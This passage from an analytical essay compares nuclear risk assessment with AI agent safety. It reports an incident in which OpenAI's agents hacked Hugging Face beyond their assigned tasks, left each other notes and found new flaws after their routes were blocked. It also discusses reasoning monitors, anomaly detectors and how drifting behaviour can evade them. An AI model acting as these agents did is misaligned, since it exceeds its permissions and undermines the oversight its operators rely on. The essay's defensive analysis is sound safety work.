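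OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now monitors its agents' tool use more closely and examines much more of their written reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reading the reasoning is especially promising for catching failures that the risk model doesn't list. Agents that joined the attack recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, and a monitor can look for such statements without knowing what the agent will do next.

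METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. This is probably the most useful practice the industry could copy from nuclear power, and it doesn't require anyone to accept PRA. The second row of the table shows its weak point. The alert worked and the staff found the cause, but the test continued.

### Strict defaults and unfamiliar actions

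The simplest protection against an unlisted danger is to treat every action as high-risk until somebody has shown that it isn't, as nuclear plants do with unrated equipment. This would catch new kinds of agent action, but the extra approvals could bring back approval fatigue. If 1% of the 552,110 actions in the worked example fitted no existing class, people would have to approve about 5,500 more a year, or 15 a day, compared with 110 a year for migrations and backup settings.

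A strict default also doesn't stop a familiar action taken for an unfamiliar purpose. The agents in July used a service that OpenAI had approved for installing software. A permission limited to the requests needed to install software would have been harder to misuse.

Software could instead send an action to a person when it looks unlike the agent's normal behaviour. A detector that wrongly flags just one ordinary action in 1,000 would add about 550 approvals a year in the example. Normal behaviour can also drift. The agents began leaving each other notes in May, so a detector trained on activity from May and June would not have flagged the notes in July. Engineers need to check what is in the record before using it to define normal behaviour.

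### Limits that don't depend on the estimate

Some limits, such as the 30-day backstop on repairs at nuclear plants, work even if the risk model is badly wrong. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They doubt that anyone can yet give such guarantees for the inside of an AI model, but a company can put fixed limits around it. In the token example, a cap of 100,000 file reads a year would have cut the expected losses through the overlooked route from 0.01 to 0.002 a year, even if nobody knew the route existed. Removing the tokens from the machine would have cut those losses to nearly zero.

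Fixed limits can fail as well. After the trouble in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, but within days the agents found another flaw in the same service. A single limit enforced by software is only as reliable as that software, and these agents were unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. The limits least likely to fail are those that remove something the agent would need, such as a password or a network connection.

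### Searching more widely for hazards

Analysts can also try to list more failures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues propose a framework called "PRA for AI" in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They argue that fault trees are insufficient for systems that can produce failure paths nobody has drawn, and compare modelling these systems to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

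One method starts with the features of the AI system instead of a list of known accidents. Assessors examine what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do and which parts of society it could affect. They ask how these features combine, and how the system could cause harm by being too competent or by being incompetent. They trace paths forward from a feature to a harm and backward from a harm to the features that would make it possible. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions.

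This might have helped OpenAI, because an assessor who paired "good at finding software flaws" with "shares a service with thousands of other agents" would have had a reason to ask what the agents could do together. But that pairing is easier to spot in hindsight, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Forty features make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Somebody has to decide which to pursue, and can again dismiss the one that matters. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method gives a complete guarantee, and recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks.

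Filling gaps is also expensive and can introduce new errors. Kee and Johnson put the five-year cost of adding fires to an American plant's PRA at $2.2 million to $6.3 million. They say that since the Browns Ferry fire drew attention to the problem, estimates of how often serious fires happen have been consistently higher than the data. Exaggerating fire risks, like exaggerating earthquake risks, can hide the importance of other equipment.

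### Whether classical PRA suits AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and concludes that classical PRA fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. Classical PRA assumes that people can broadly identify the ways a system may fail before it does. Jackson, Raman and colleagues think this holds for nuclear power and aerospace but not for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They regard "PRA for AI" as a robust and defensible adaptation, but Wisakanto is an author of both papers. Neither the framework's logic nor this endorsement is evidence that the framework finds hazards that other methods miss.

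Their contrast with nuclear power seems too sharp. The Lewis group also thought a complete list was impossible for reactors, and three of the industry's worst incidents came from failures that its models had left out or misjudged. Listing failures is still easier for reactors, because a reactor doesn't look for ways around its safety systems and its design changes slowly enough for the list to improve after each accident.

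Jackson and colleagues are also concerned mainly with catastrophes, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control. Sorting the tool calls of a company's agents can be a much smaller problem, depending on what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds of up to £50 can cause harm in only a few ways, and a careful analyst could probably list nearly all of them. An agent with a command line, an internet connection and access to passwords can do almost anything a programmer can. Any list of the ways it could cause harm will always have gaps, and removing permissions it doesn't need will reduce those gaps more than another round of analysis.
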